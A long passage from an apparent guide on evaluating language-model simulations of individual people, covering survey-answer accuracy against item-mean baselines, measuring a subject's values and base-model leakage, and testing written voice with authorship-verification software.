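The 3 is the person-by-item signal, her particular liking for camping. If she answers 8 one day and 10 another, the one-point differences from her usual 9 are noise.

If we predict the item mean for all three people, we miss by 2 points on average, which is an accuracy of 80%. Adding the person signals doesn't raise the accuracy in this table. Only the person-by-item signal shows that Irene should go camping, Petra to the opera and Daniel to the party.

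After subtracting the item means, the remaining variance is 54.8% person-by-item signal, 6.4% person signal, and the 38.8% noise mentioned earlier. The noise share comes from the questions that the Twin-2K-500 participants answered twice. The reliable differences between people are therefore mostly in how they respond to particular questions.

The simulations recovered about a third of the person signal but only about a tenth of the person-by-item signal. A participant's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal. Noise in the earlier answer kept that figure below 100%, which is another reason a retest isn't a strict upper limit.

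The records may have lacked the information, or the model may have failed to use it. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, explained 15.4% of the variance left after subtracting the item means, compared with 5.3% for the language model, which is some evidence that the model failed to use information in the records. But the regression could learn from other participants' answers to the same question, which the language model never saw, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

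The item mean also beat the simulations in the other three datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined. In one of these, from Peng and colleagues, newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1. Ahn and colleagues didn't analyze Park and colleagues' simulations, which did 13.5 points better than always guessing the most common answer.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

A correlation can be computed across questions or across people. In the invented table, the item means are 5, 4 and 6, and Daniel's ratings are 3, 1 and 8. Across the three questions, the item means correlate with Daniel's ratings at 0.97 because he, like the average person, likes parties best and opera least, even though the means contain nothing specific to him. Across people, the item mean on any one question can't correlate with anything, because it is the same for everyone.

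Some of the most impressive figures are correlations across one person's answers. On the personality questionnaire, Park and colleagues' demographics-only simulations had a correlation of 0.73 across each participant's five traits, but their average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as for giving everyone the sample's average. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested several newer models. Correlations across one person's answers were medium to large on the Twin-2K-500 tasks, but correlations across people were mostly below 0.30. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), which also used Twin-2K-500, found a median correlation across people of 0.028, according to Ahn and colleagues.

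Scoring doesn't explain the whole difference. Park and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.64 on GSS questions with ordered options, compared with 0.76 for the retest. This appears to be a correlation across people, and it is far above Peng and colleagues' 0.20, probably because Park and colleagues' material was closer to the questions. Park and colleagues had Opus 5.5 check the transcripts of 200 participants. The interviews stated the answer to 10.5% of the GSS questions and stated or implied it for 41.4%. The participants' other survey answers stated or implied the answer for 54.8%. For the economic games, where the extra material didn't help, the interviews gave grounds for inferring the answer in only 5.5% of cases.

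Other studies fit this explanation. In Ahn and colleagues' analysis of Twin-2K-500, the person-by-item signal the model recovered accounted for 13.4% of the variance left after item means were removed on policy questions, but only 0.4% on most other questions. Zhang and Ma found that answers selected for their relevance to personality predicted it almost as well as the full record. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) simulated 500 Germans using a long-running household survey and tested the simulations on 183 other questions from it. Their best correlation across people was 0.59, although the survey had not been designed for simulations. With the full record, the model was also more accurate when given a person's past answers verbatim than when given a written summary of them.

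Giving the model a person's interview and survey answers also reduced some of the distortions that Peng and colleagues found. Park and colleagues' simulations based only on demographics agreed with a generic simulation 75% of the time and with the actual person 61% of the time. Simulations based on interview and survey answers agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time, but they were still too rational in the games.

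Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, which raised its score from 69.0% to 75.2% when it had the full material. The training data contained other participants' answers to the same 150 questions, so the model could learn how people with a given background tended to answer each one. A family can't do this because it requires a large survey, which a company might have.

Fine-tuning may not help when the questions are new. Ahn and colleagues examined a model that its developers had fine-tuned on 170 social science studies. After the item means were subtracted, its predictions explained 7.6% of the variance in the studies used for training but 0.7% in 40 unseen studies, where an untuned model explained 1.8%. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the Twin-2K-500 answers likewise reduced the person-by-item signal the model recovered in Peng and colleagues' new studies. Toubia and colleagues' fine-tuning,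 on only 500 participants, lowered accuracy from 71.7% to 69.6%, for reasons that are less clear.

All of these models learned from many people's answers, so these results don't show whether a LoRA trained only on Irene's writing, as the previous section describes, would help the simulation predict her opinions.

### What carries over to one person

A simulation of Irene could do much better or worse than the average over a thousand simulated people, so Owen has to test it on her answers. With only one subject, he can't calculate a correlation across people.

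Owen can still check whether the simulation captures what is distinctive about Irene. Suppose she gives the most common answer to 90 of her 150 questions and a different answer to the other 60. A baseline that always gives the most common answer scores 60% overall but gets none of the 60 right. A simulation that gets 80 of the 90 and 25 of the 60 scores 70% and captures a good deal of what is distinctive about her. Another might get 88 of the 90 but only 5 of the 60. Its overall score of 62% looks respectable, but it simulates people in general. Owen needs to look at both groups, because a simulation that gave odd answers to everything might do well on the 60 alone.

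On numerical scales, he can subtract the item's published mean from both Irene's answer and the simulation's, then check whether the two differences have the same sign and about the same size. This applies Ahn and colleagues' method to one person.

He can also compare the simulation with the wrong person's answers. When Ahn and colleagues swapped predictions between participants in Peng and colleagues' data, the variance that the simulations explained fell from 4.4% to almost nothing. Owen could ask Petra to answer the same 150 questions for herself. Where she and her mother disagree, the simulation should give her mother's answer. If it gives Petra's about as often, it has probably learned what the family has in common.

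Park and colleagues' results also suggest marking each question, before the test, according to whether Irene's papers state the answer, imply it or don't address it. An overall score would hide differences in accuracy between these groups. A simulation might score 90% on the stated answers but do no better than a prediction from demographics on questions the papers don't address. It would still be useful if it declined to answer those questions or labelled its answers as guesses.

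The test has to be fairly long. Suppose the simulation beats the demographics-only baseline by 14 points over 150 questions, and only one of the two is right on 55 of them. The margin of error on the 14 points is then about plus or minus 9 points. With 40 questions and the same proportions, it would be about 18 points, too wide to show that the simulation was better.

### When the subject has died

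Ruth can't give her father, Frank, a questionnaire. The closest published test to her situation is *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026), which gave models people's Facebook posts and had the models fill in a 60-question personality test as each person. Answers based on the posts were not consistently more accurate than answers produced without them, or than answers drawn from the general population's scores. The models did worst on people with unusually high or low scores, and more text didn't reliably help. The four models, among them GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, are old, and newer ones may make better use of the same posts. But working from an archive alone will probably be harder than what Park and colleagues did.

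If Ruth gave the simulation a personality test and the result sounded like Frank, that would be weak evidence that the simulation gives his answers. Zhang and Ma found that the questions on such tests related to the underlying traits differently for simulations than for people, so the same score can mean something different when it comes from a simulation. In their main comparison, more than half of the questions differed significantly in how strongly they were linked to the rest of the test.

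Frank's letters from 2004 and 2005 make a better test because Ruth kept them out of the first version. Before anyone runs the simulation, someone other than Ruth should read the letters and write a question, with three or four possible answers, for every clear opinion or choice in them. The wording mustn't give the answer away. "Did Frank think the new bypass was worth building?" is fair, but "Why did Frank object to the bypass?" reveals that he objected.

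For the baselines, Ruth can use a survey from the period or ask a couple of dozen people of about Frank's age and background. She can also run the base model with only his age, trade and politics. Nothing fully replaces a retest, but if Frank wrote about some subjects twice within a few months, she can count how often he agreed with himself. That count may be misleading, since people often return to a subject because they have changed their mind. It would also help to ask a friend of Frank's who hasn't read the letters to answer the questions as Frank would have.

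Suppose that the letters yield 40 questions, with these results:

| Who answered | Correct out of 40 |
| --- | --- |
| Commonest answer | 22 |
| Base model with demographics only | 23 |
| Simulation | 27 |
| Frank's friend | 29 |

The simulation's score is encouragingly close to the friend's, but it is only four questions higher than the demographics-only model's. If the simulation was right on nine questions that the demographics-only model got wrong, and wrong on five that the model got right, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 42% of the time. Ruth can't yet say that the letters have made any difference.

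She could get more questions by also holding out the letters from 2002 and 2003 and rebuilding the test version without them. Even then, the test would cover only what Frank thought worth writing down, and he wrote to his daughter more often about train fares than about his own happiness.

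## Testing whether it holds the person's values

Irene's simulation could match her answers to 130 of her 150 questions and still advise Petra in a way Irene never would have. Most of the questions concern one matter at a time, but advice often means giving up one good thing for another. Owen therefore also has to test whether the simulation's advice reflects what Irene thought important and what she would sacrifice for it.

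### Values, opinions and choices

A value is something a person considers important, a belief is something she thinks is true, and a preference is something she picks over something else. Yun, Su and Wang (2026) draw these distinctions in *AI and My Values*, using psychologist Shalom Schwartz's definition of values as "trans-situational goals" that guide a person's life. An opinion is a judgment about one matter, and usually rests on both values and beliefs. If Irene opposed building on the flood plain, she may have cared about the wetland, or she may have thought the houses would flood. A simulation that has her opinion but the wrong reason for it will get her opinion wrong when someone proposes building on a dry meadow.

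People also state values that they don't act on. One participant in the study by Yun and colleagues gave caring for nature 5 out of 6, while a model that had read her chats gave it 2. She thought the lower score was fair, because she cared a lot but did little about it. The right score depends on whether the target specification is based on what the subject did or what she would have endorsed.

### Why the order of values matters

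Suppose Irene and Owen both rate honesty and loyalty 6 out of 6. When they worked together, a younger surveyor skipped the second measurement of a boundary and asked each of them to tell the client he had taken it. Owen did, but Irene told the client the truth, then gave up her Saturday to help the younger surveyor measure the boundary again.

A simple model of their choice is that a person lies when

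loyalty weight × friend's loss > honesty weight × harm done by the lie.

Suppose Irene and Owen are each deciding whether to lie to a client to protect a friend, where the friend stands to lose 8 units and the lie does 6 units of harm. If Irene gives loyalty a weight of 2 and honesty a weight of 3, loyalty scores 16 and honesty 18, so she tells the truth. If Owen's weights are the other way round, loyalty scores 24 and honesty 12, so he lies. Nobody really calculates like this, but the example shows what a test can miss. Irene and Owen would give the same answers if asked whether they would lie to a client for no reason, or help a friend when it required no lie. A simulation with Owen's weights would therefore match Irene's answers on twenty such questions. Varying the friend's loss while keeping the lie's harm at 6 would reveal the difference, because Owen starts lying when the loss passes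 4 and Irene only when it passes 9.

Language models do get the order wrong in this way. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) asked models which of two patients should receive a kidney and compared their choices with people's. When the patients differed only in age or only in drinking, the models mostly agreed with the majority of people, who favoured the younger patient or the lighter drinker. The study then compared the models with 289 people on all 28 possible pairs of eight patient profiles, which combined age, drinking and health. People generally put age ahead of drinking, but many of the models did the reverse. Two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of drinking or health, while people made exceptions.

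### Schwartz's 19 values

In Schwartz's theory, people everywhere recognise the same basic values but rank them differently. The current version has 19 values arranged in a circle. Neighbouring values serve similar goals, while values on opposite sides, such as tradition and the search for novelty, tend to conflict.

| Group | Values | A statement from the questionnaire |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Openness to change | Self-direction of thought, self-direction of action, stimulation, hedonism | It is important to her to form her views independently. |
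| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power over people, power through wealth, face (public image) | It is important to her to be wealthy. |
| Conservation | Personal security, societal security, tradition, obeying rules, not upsetting people, humility | It is important to her to obey all the laws. |
| Self-transcendence | Caring for those close to her, dependability, concern for justice, nature, tolerance | It is important to her to care for nature. |

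The questionnaire has 57 such statements, three for each value. The subject rates each one from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Some people give high ratings to everything, so the score for a value is

mean of its three ratings − mean of all 57 ratings.

If Irene's ratings for tradition average 5 and all her ratings average 4.2, tradition scores +0.8. If her daughter Petra also averages 5 for tradition but 5.4 overall, it scores −0.4. They gave tradition the same rating, but it ranks high among Irene's values and low among Petra's.

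The questionnaire takes about twenty minutes, so a living subject should fill it in. It wouldn't distinguish Irene from Owen, though, because neither honesty nor loyalty is one of the 19 values, and Irene and Owen would both give a 6 to being "a dependable and trustworthy friend".

### Twenty people and a chatbot called Day

Yun and colleagues tested how well a model could work out people's values from ordinary conversation. Their 20 participants, all in their twenties, chatted for about a month with Day, a chatbot that ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and behaved like a curious friend. Its instructions didn't mention values. Participants sent an average of 159 messages each and also filled in Schwartz's questionnaire. Each then spent about two hours judging AI models' interpretations of the chats.

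The participants first explored a map of topics that a model had extracted from their chats, and 18 of the 20 agreed that it was accurate. Some noticed that it covered only what they happened to talk about. One said that anyone who heard mostly about her job would base their picture of her on it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro then filled in the questionnaire as each participant, using only the chats. It gave the participant's exact rating 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time, but a random guess on a six-point scale would come within one point of most answers half the time. The model's scores for the values correlated with the participants' own at about 0.58. Some of that correlation may come from priorities that most people share, such as putting family above expensive possessions, and the study has no item-mean baseline to show how much.

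Results varied a good deal between values. The last column below is weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and penalises large errors more than small ones. It is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Value | Exact rating | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Tradition | 19.0% | 54.0% | 0.15 |
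| Societal security | 20.6% | 54.0% | 0.08 |
| Face | 19.0% | 50.8% | 0.07 |
| Self-direction of thought | 38.1% | 74.6% | 0.01 |

On self-direction of thought, the model's rating was within a point of the participant's own three times out of four, but its ratings barely distinguished participants who valued it more from those who valued it less. Presumably nearly everyone rated it highly, and so did the model.

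The model also overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition. Yun and colleagues suspect that this bias came from its training data. Another possible cause is that the model treated values a person hadn't mentioned as unimportant. One man gave 5 for wanting a secure and stable country, but the model gave him 2 because the subject had never come up. Few people in their twenties discuss their family's customs with a chatbot, so this error would affect tradition most. A builder can correct it by asking the person more questions, but that won't fix a bias in the model.

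Other errors came from overinterpreting details. The model inferred that one participant didn't care about wealth, partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab. It treated another participant's enjoyment of provoking the chatbot as a desire for power over people, and scored that desire 5 when he had scored it 2.

To test how well a model could speak for them, participants rated how much each of its replies to five questions was "like me", on a scale from 1 to 6. One question was about wealth, another was about community versus individual freedom, and the other three were ones the participant would ask a possible new friend. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote four replies to each question, each from different material, and participants saw them unlabelled.

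| Basis of the reply | Wealth | Community or freedom | Participant's own questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The participant's chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| The participant's questionnaire scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| The opposite of the participant's values | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

Participants rated replies based on nineteen numbers from a questionnaire almost as much "like me" as replies based on a month of conversation. That rating covers both what a reply says and how it says it, and some participants said a reply expressed their belief in words they would never use. Style could also have helped participants spot the replies based on opposite values. One such reply argued for individual liberty in stiff academic prose and appeared next to a chatty reply based on the participant's own messages. Replies based on random values still scored around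 the middle of the scale, sometimes because participants found them nice.

By the end, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values. This figure measures their opinion of AI in general, not whether the model had understood them, so it shouldn't be treated as a success rate. When they compared unlabelled charts of their values, 15 preferred the chart from their own questionnaire to the model's.

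The model's explanations also persuaded people when it was wrong. The man who had rated a secure country 5 began to agree with the model's rating of 2 after reading its explanation that he didn't really think about it. Yun and colleagues warn about this effect and separate perceived from actual alignment throughout. A fluent reply could persuade Petra in the same way, so her agreement that it shows her mother's values isn't enough to establish that it does.

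### Predicting one person's choices about kidneys

In an appendix, Dickerson and colleagues report a test that persuasion could not affect. Each of 132 people had made 40 choices between two kidney patients, described by age, number of dependent children and drinks per day. The researchers gave a language model 20 of a person's choices and asked it to make the other 20 as that person would. They also trained two simple programs, a decision tree and a very small neural network, on the same 20 choices. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient is over 50.

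| Predictor | Correct without the person's choices | Correct with 20 of them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.2% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 57.2% |
| Decision tree | – | 76.6% |
| Small neural network | – | 82.4% |

Of the eight language models, four improved when given the person's choices and four got worse. The best language model scored 18 points below the small neural network, so the 20 choices contained useful information that the language models did not extract.

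In a related test, simple programs trained on everyone's choices together scored about 77%, so some, and perhaps much, of what the programs trained on one person's choices learned was priorities that most people share. The language models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Simple programs are also far better suited to three numbers per patient than to thirty years of letters. Because the choices concern strangers, they are weak evidence of what a patient would want for herself.

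For a living subject, Owen could still use the method. If Irene made 40 choices between invented cases, he could fit a decision tree to them, put its rules into words and add those to the persona prompt. Nobody seems to have tested whether this helps, but he could check by testing the prompt on choices he had left out when fitting the tree.

### When the base model's values show through

Developers train language models to be helpful, considerate and harmless, and that training shapes the same weights that produce Irene's replies. Where few records show her views, the model falls back on tendencies from its training, so the simulation may be milder, less devout and more modern than she was.

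Those habits consistently favor certain values. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), models with no persona gave more weight to preventing harm and to fairness than to authority and purity. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared models' and people's judgments of 1,618 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum. The models' ten most frequently mentioned values made up 81.6% of all the values in their reasons, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Models given personas with an age and gender came no closer to people's judgments than the best models did without a persona.

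These are the models' defaults, and they don't prove that the same values carry over into a detailed simulation. But if they do, that could explain the underestimate of tradition in the chats with Day and the ideological slant that Peng and colleagues found in survey simulations.

*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence from fiction. Models played 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels, working from a description of each character's traits. Other language models then listed the inconsistencies in each performance and graded how serious they were.

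| Character | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Moral paragon | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoist | 2.71 |
| Villain | 2.62 |

Scores start from 5, and each inconsistency lowers the score by at least half a point. The drop from flawed-but-good characters to egoists therefore amounts to slightly less than one extra minor inconsistency per performance. Models had the most trouble with deceitful and manipulative characters, and often replaced scheming with open aggression. A model's general popularity with users poorly predicted how well it played villains.

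This is mildly good news for most families, because ordinary people are flawed but good, and the models played such characters almost as well as morally perfect ones. A model is more likely to misrepresent a father who was charming and selfish. But the characters were invented, and the language models that graded the results may share the blind spots of the models they graded. The study also didn't test devout or old-fashioned characters separately, so the evidence that models soften such people's views remains indirect.

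### Testing for leakage in one subject

Owen can test for leakage by asking the base model the same questions without any persona. He should pick questions on which Irene and the base model differ widely, and calculate

leakage = (Irene's answer − simulation's answer) / (Irene's answer − base model's answer).

Leakage is 0 if the simulation gives Irene's answer and 1 if it gives the base model's. For example, Irene, a regular churchgoer, might rate working on a Sunday 8 out of 10 for wrongness. If the base model rates it 2 and the simulation rates it 5, the leakage is (8 − 5)/(8 − 2), or 50%. One question is weak evidence, but an average near 50% over twenty questions would be a serious fault.

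Some simulations avoid strong answers, which can look like leakage. To tell the difference, Owen should include questions on which Irene's view is moderate and the base model's is extreme. A simulation that is only cautious will stay near the middle on these, but leakage will move its answers towards the extreme. He can also run Irene's records on a second base model from another company. Since the records are the same, any change in the answers comes from the models.

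Leakage in longer replies often takes the form of a softening sentence at the end. Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior*, developed a way to catch this. They split a text into sentences, score each from 1 to 5 for a trait, and calculate

consistency = 1 − 2 × standard deviation / (highest possible score − lowest possible score).

Suppose a reply about working on Sundays has four sentences that score 5, 5, 1 and 1 for strictness. The first two condemn Sunday work, and the last two say everyone must find their own balance. Every sentence in another reply scores 3. Both replies average 3, but the first reply's consistency is 0 and the second's is 1. Shin and colleagues used this method on personality traits. They used GPT-4o as the scorer, and its scores agreed fairly well with those of human judges. When the method is used for values, someone who knew Irene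 should check the scoring.

### Whether to reproduce prejudices

In 1979 Frank Ashworth wrote to his brother Alec that the printing works should stop taking on Pakistani apprentices. In 1996, when he had his own shop, he hired a young man whose parents came from Lahore. He never mentioned the letter again. Ruth and her son have to decide how Frank's simulation should treat the letter.

There is a good case for including the prejudice. Frank's grandson wants to understand a union man of 1985, and if the simulation left the prejudice out, he would conclude that Frank's solidarity extended to everyone. Ruth remembers arguing with her father about immigration, and a simulation that denied his views would contradict her memory. Removing prejudices also requires someone to decide which of Frank's opinions count as prejudices, and a later steward might add his religion or his politics to the list.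 A participant in the study by Yun and colleagues made the related point that in a simulation of a particular person "we want a very specific, user bias".

The case against reproducing Frank's prejudice is that he wrote the letter once, to his brother, while a simulation could produce new insults on request, about people he never met, and direct them at a grandson's wife. Frank can't apologise to her or reconsider, as his hiring in 1996 suggests he might have. A model may also portray the prejudice inaccurately. Yi and colleagues found that models turn a schemer into a bully, so they may turn Frank's grumbling into a rant that he would have been ashamed of.

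Much of this disagreement goes away if the simulation reports the prejudice instead of voicing it. When the grandson asks, it can step out of character and tell him what Frank wrote in 1979 and whom he hired in 1996. It should never deny a documented view, invent a kinder one, or apply the old view to new people. This loses some fidelity, because the Frank of 1985 would have told Alec plainly what he thought. A historian working alone might reasonably want the simulation to do the same, but for a family the third-person report is the better default. The target specification should record this choice so that a tester doesn't count it as an error.

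### A short protocol

1. Collect 20 to 30 dilemmas from the subject's life in which two things she valued came into conflict. A living subject can supply them. For a dead one, someone other than the builder should take them from held-out letters and leave out what she decided.
2. For each dilemma, record her choice, her main reason, and how strongly she felt on a scale from 0 to 10. A living subject should also say what would have changed her mind.
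3. Put each dilemma to the simulation five times in separate conversations, and to the base model with no persona. Allow "I can't decide" as an answer.
4. Have two people score the choices and the reasons separately, without knowing which system wrote them. A reason counts only if it puts the same consideration first.
5. Compare the strength of feeling, and note whether the simulation is too strong or too weak.
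6. Argue against each answer once. *ExpertIVS* (2026) similarly uses debates to test whether simulated people keep to their values. The simulation should give way only to arguments that would have moved the subject.

Strength needs its own score because models tend to sound surer than people. When Dickerson and colleagues gave models the option of flipping a coin to choose between patients, the models rarely used it, although people often did. Fine-tuning on people's choices made the models give undecided answers more often, but over 60% of those answers came in cases where the person had made a choice.

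Here are three of Irene's dilemmas, with her strength of feeling in brackets.

| Dilemma | Irene | Simulation | Choice | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cover for a colleague who skipped a measurement? | No, because people will build on that line (9) | No, because a lie would weigh on her (6) | Right | Wrong |
| Lend her brother the holiday money? | Yes, because he is family (5) | Yes, because he is family (9) | Right | Right |
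| Take a well-paid job on a Sunday? | No, because the day belongs to God (8) | No, because she needs a day of rest (5) | Right | Wrong |

The simulation makes all three choices correctly, but only one for Irene's reason. If the client offered her Tuesday off instead, it would probably take the Sunday job, and Irene would still refuse.

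## Testing the voice

Owen can repair Irene's simulation so that it turns down the Sunday job for her own reason. But it might then write that it "deeply values the sanctity of the Sabbath", when Irene would have written that Sunday is God's and the client can wait. Petra would know at once that her mother didn't write the simulation's sentence. Voice here means the written voice, because even a perfect copy of how Irene sounded wouldn't make that sentence more like her. Software that compares texts and people who knew Irene can both test the written voice, but they often disagree.

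### What voice consists of

Almost any thought can be worded in many ways, and a writer consistently prefers some of them. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023), a survey, calls the resulting pattern a writing style. It includes word choice, from small words like "though" and "anyway" to favourite expressions, as well as sentence structure, punctuation, habitual misspellings and emojis. Humour and length matter too, because people differ in how much they tease or joke and in whether they answer in four words or a page. In a live chat, the voice also includes timing, such as whether someone replies at once in five short bursts or thinks for a minute and sends one message.

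An imitator can easily copy a visible habit and still get it wrong. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie during a cruise and then emailed her family and friends as Debbie for almost three years. He had noticed that she used semicolons, so he used them too, but forensic linguists saw that his served a different grammatical function from hers.

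Language models often overdo such habits. Ruth can check for this by counting a few features in Frank's held-out letters and in the same amount of text from his simulation. The counts below are invented.

| Feature | Frank's letters | Simulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average sentence, in words | 11 | 18 |
| "Mind you", per 1,000 words | 1.5 | 9 |
| Exclamation marks, per 1,000 words | 0 | 4 |
| Average letter, in words | 240 | 245 |

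The simulation uses "mind you" six times as often as Frank did, which caricatures his habit. The matching average letter length could also mislead Ruth. According to the survey, nobody's style is perfectly consistent, so she should look at the spread as well as the average. If Frank's letters run from 90 to 600 words and the simulation's all run to about 245, the simulation hasn't captured how much his letters varied in length.

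### How software judges authorship

Authorship verification means deciding whether the same person wrote two texts. Forensic linguists use it on disputed emails and messages. Verification software compares a questioned text with texts a person is known to have written and scores how similar they are.

Many verifiers turn each text into a vector, like the retrieval software in an earlier section, but they are trained to give similar vectors to texts by the same author instead of texts on the same subject. The distance between two texts is 1 minus the similarity of their vectors. To decide how small a distance counts as a match, researchers measure many pairs whose authors they know. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, did this with Amazon reviews of about 700 words by 2,144 people. Two reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart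 on average, and two by different people 0.371. The threshold that best separated the two groups was 0.265. The groups overlap, so the software makes mistakes, but a same-author pair was closer than a different-author pair about 96% of the time.

A verifier can also report how strong the evidence is. Zeng and Nini use the log-likelihood ratio,

LLR = log [ P(score | same author) / P(score | different authors) ].

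The log-likelihood ratio is positive when the score is more likely if one person wrote both texts, negative when it is more likely if different people wrote them, and near zero when it is about equally likely either way.

Owen can turn the distances into a fidelity score for Irene:

voice score = (D_other − D_sim) / (D_other − D_own).

All three distances are measured from the same set of letters that Irene certainly wrote. D_own is the average distance to her held-out letters, D_other to letters by other people of her age and background, and D_sim to the simulation's letters. The score is 1 if the simulation's letters are as close to that set as her held-out letters are, and 0 if they are only as close as other people's letters. With the averages from the Amazon reviews, an imitation at a distance of 0.300 would score (0.371 − 0.300) / (0.371 − 0.197), or 0.41.

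Owen should measure all three distances himself, because a dividing line that works for product reviews may be wrong for letters. He also needs enough text, since a verifier can do little with a reply as short as "Yes, but not on Sunday". He can join short replies together, as Zeng and Nini did when they combined tweets into questioned texts of 500 tokens.

### How prompted imitations score

In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested how well six models could imitate 400 everyday writers. Each model received five samples of a writer's work and a summary of another text by the same person, then wrote its own version of that text. A verifier compared this version with the original. As a baseline, four of the models also wrote from the summary alone.

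| Type of text | Judged same author, with five samples | Judged same author, with no samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| News articles | 95–97% | 93–94% |
| Emails | 96–97% | 85–86% |
| Reddit posts | 50–66% | 49–57% |
| Blogs | 17–21% | 8–10% |

Only the first column's gain over the last is evidence of imitation, and for the four models with both scores it ranges from 2 to 13 percentage points. The first column alone overstates how well models imitate journalists, since a model that had never seen the journalist's writing passed at least 93% of the time, presumably because its article and the real one reported the same news.

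Giving the models ten samples instead of two made little difference. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text made the results worse, and the pass rate for emails fell from 95% to 81%. Wang and colleagues suspect that samples on one topic show less of the writer's range. A builder who retrieves passages for their facts should therefore keep a separate, varied set in the prompt as examples of style.

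Zeng and Nini tested imitation without help from the topic. They had GPT-4o rewrite one text by an outsider in the style of each target, using emails, text messages and tweets. Three of their six verification methods also hid the topic by replacing nouns, verbs and other content words with grammatical labels. The imitations mostly failed. Nearly all the average log-likelihood ratios were negative, which counts against the target being the author, though one method's averages were often close to zero. The type of prompt made little difference, even though the prompts ranged from a single sentence to a procedure in which the model wrote three plans and five drafts and voted for the best.

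Both studies tested GPT-4o on the same collection of emails from employees of the energy company Enron, but its imitations passed 96% of the time in one study and mostly failed in the other. The most likely reason is the topic. A builder who wants to test voice should follow Zeng and Nini and use topics that don't help the verifier.

Gupta and Ishihara tested newer models, released up to January 2026. They gave each model three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in all, and had it write a review of a different kind of product. The six models produced 2,400 reviews in the styles of 100 people.

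| Writer | Judged same author | Sentences copied exactly from the samples, simple prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% | 743 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% | 11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% | 38 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0% | 2 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0% | 13 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 34 |

Gemini's success came largely from copying. One reviewer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini reused the sentence with "the developers" in place of "fitbit". The human reviewers repeated themselves across reviews only 58 times. Telling Gemini explicitly not to copy reduced its total, but only to 690. Owen should therefore search the simulation's letters for whole sentences from Irene's letters before he trusts a good voice score.

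The 100 reviewers were the most consistent writers in the collection, and Gupta and Ishihara found that consistent writers were easier to imitate. An unusual style made no reliable difference. Most people would probably be harder to imitate than these 100, although newer models may do better than the six in the table.

### Models trained on an author's books

Training on a writer's own work changes the results, as it did in the studies of private messages. In a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, the AI detector Pangram flagged 97% of the imitations produced by prompting alone but only 3% of those from models trained on an author's complete works, partly because training removed habits such as clichés. But passing a detector shows only that the text doesn't look machine-made, and the readers in that study never compared the imitations with the author's own unseen work.

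In *Generation, Evaluation, and Explanation of Novelists' Styles with Single-Token Prompts* (2025), Rezaei, Rajaei Moghadam and colleagues came closer to testing authorship. They fine-tuned models on novelists including Dickens, Austen and Twain, and trained a separate classifier on genuine sentences. The classifier found the novelists' patterns in the generated sentences. This is an easier test than verification, because a sentence can be closer to Dickens than to Austen without being much like Dickens.

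Another method uses a language model as the measuring instrument. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) trained a separate small GPT-2 model on each of eight authors and measured how well each model predicted unseen text. The measure is

loss = −(1/n) × [log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)],

which is low when the model finds the n words unsurprising. The model trained on an author's own books always had the lowest loss on that author's unseen text. The method also attributed the disputed fifteenth Oz book to Ruth Plumly Thompson, in agreement with earlier research.

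Owen could train one small model on Irene's letters and another on those of a published letter-writer of her generation, then see which better predicts the simulation's text. He should train the first model on letters that the simulation never had, or copied passages will score well. Irene's letters contain far less text than the work of eight novelists, so he should first check that the method recognises her real letters.

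### Why readers and software disagree

Readers notice a few strong signals of an author's style, but software adds up hundreds of faint ones. *Low-Resource Authorship Style Transfer* (2022) found that untrained people seemed to have more trouble than a neural network when using samples of posts to tell ordinary authors apart. In *StyleDistance* (2024), every program tested was better than people at picking an author's real text over an imitation.

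Readers can also accept a text that software rejects. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) tested a program that rewrites students' posts to make them harder to trace to their authors. Twenty-four students judged its rewrites closer to the original writer's style than those of three other methods. Agreement among the students was fairly low, at 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

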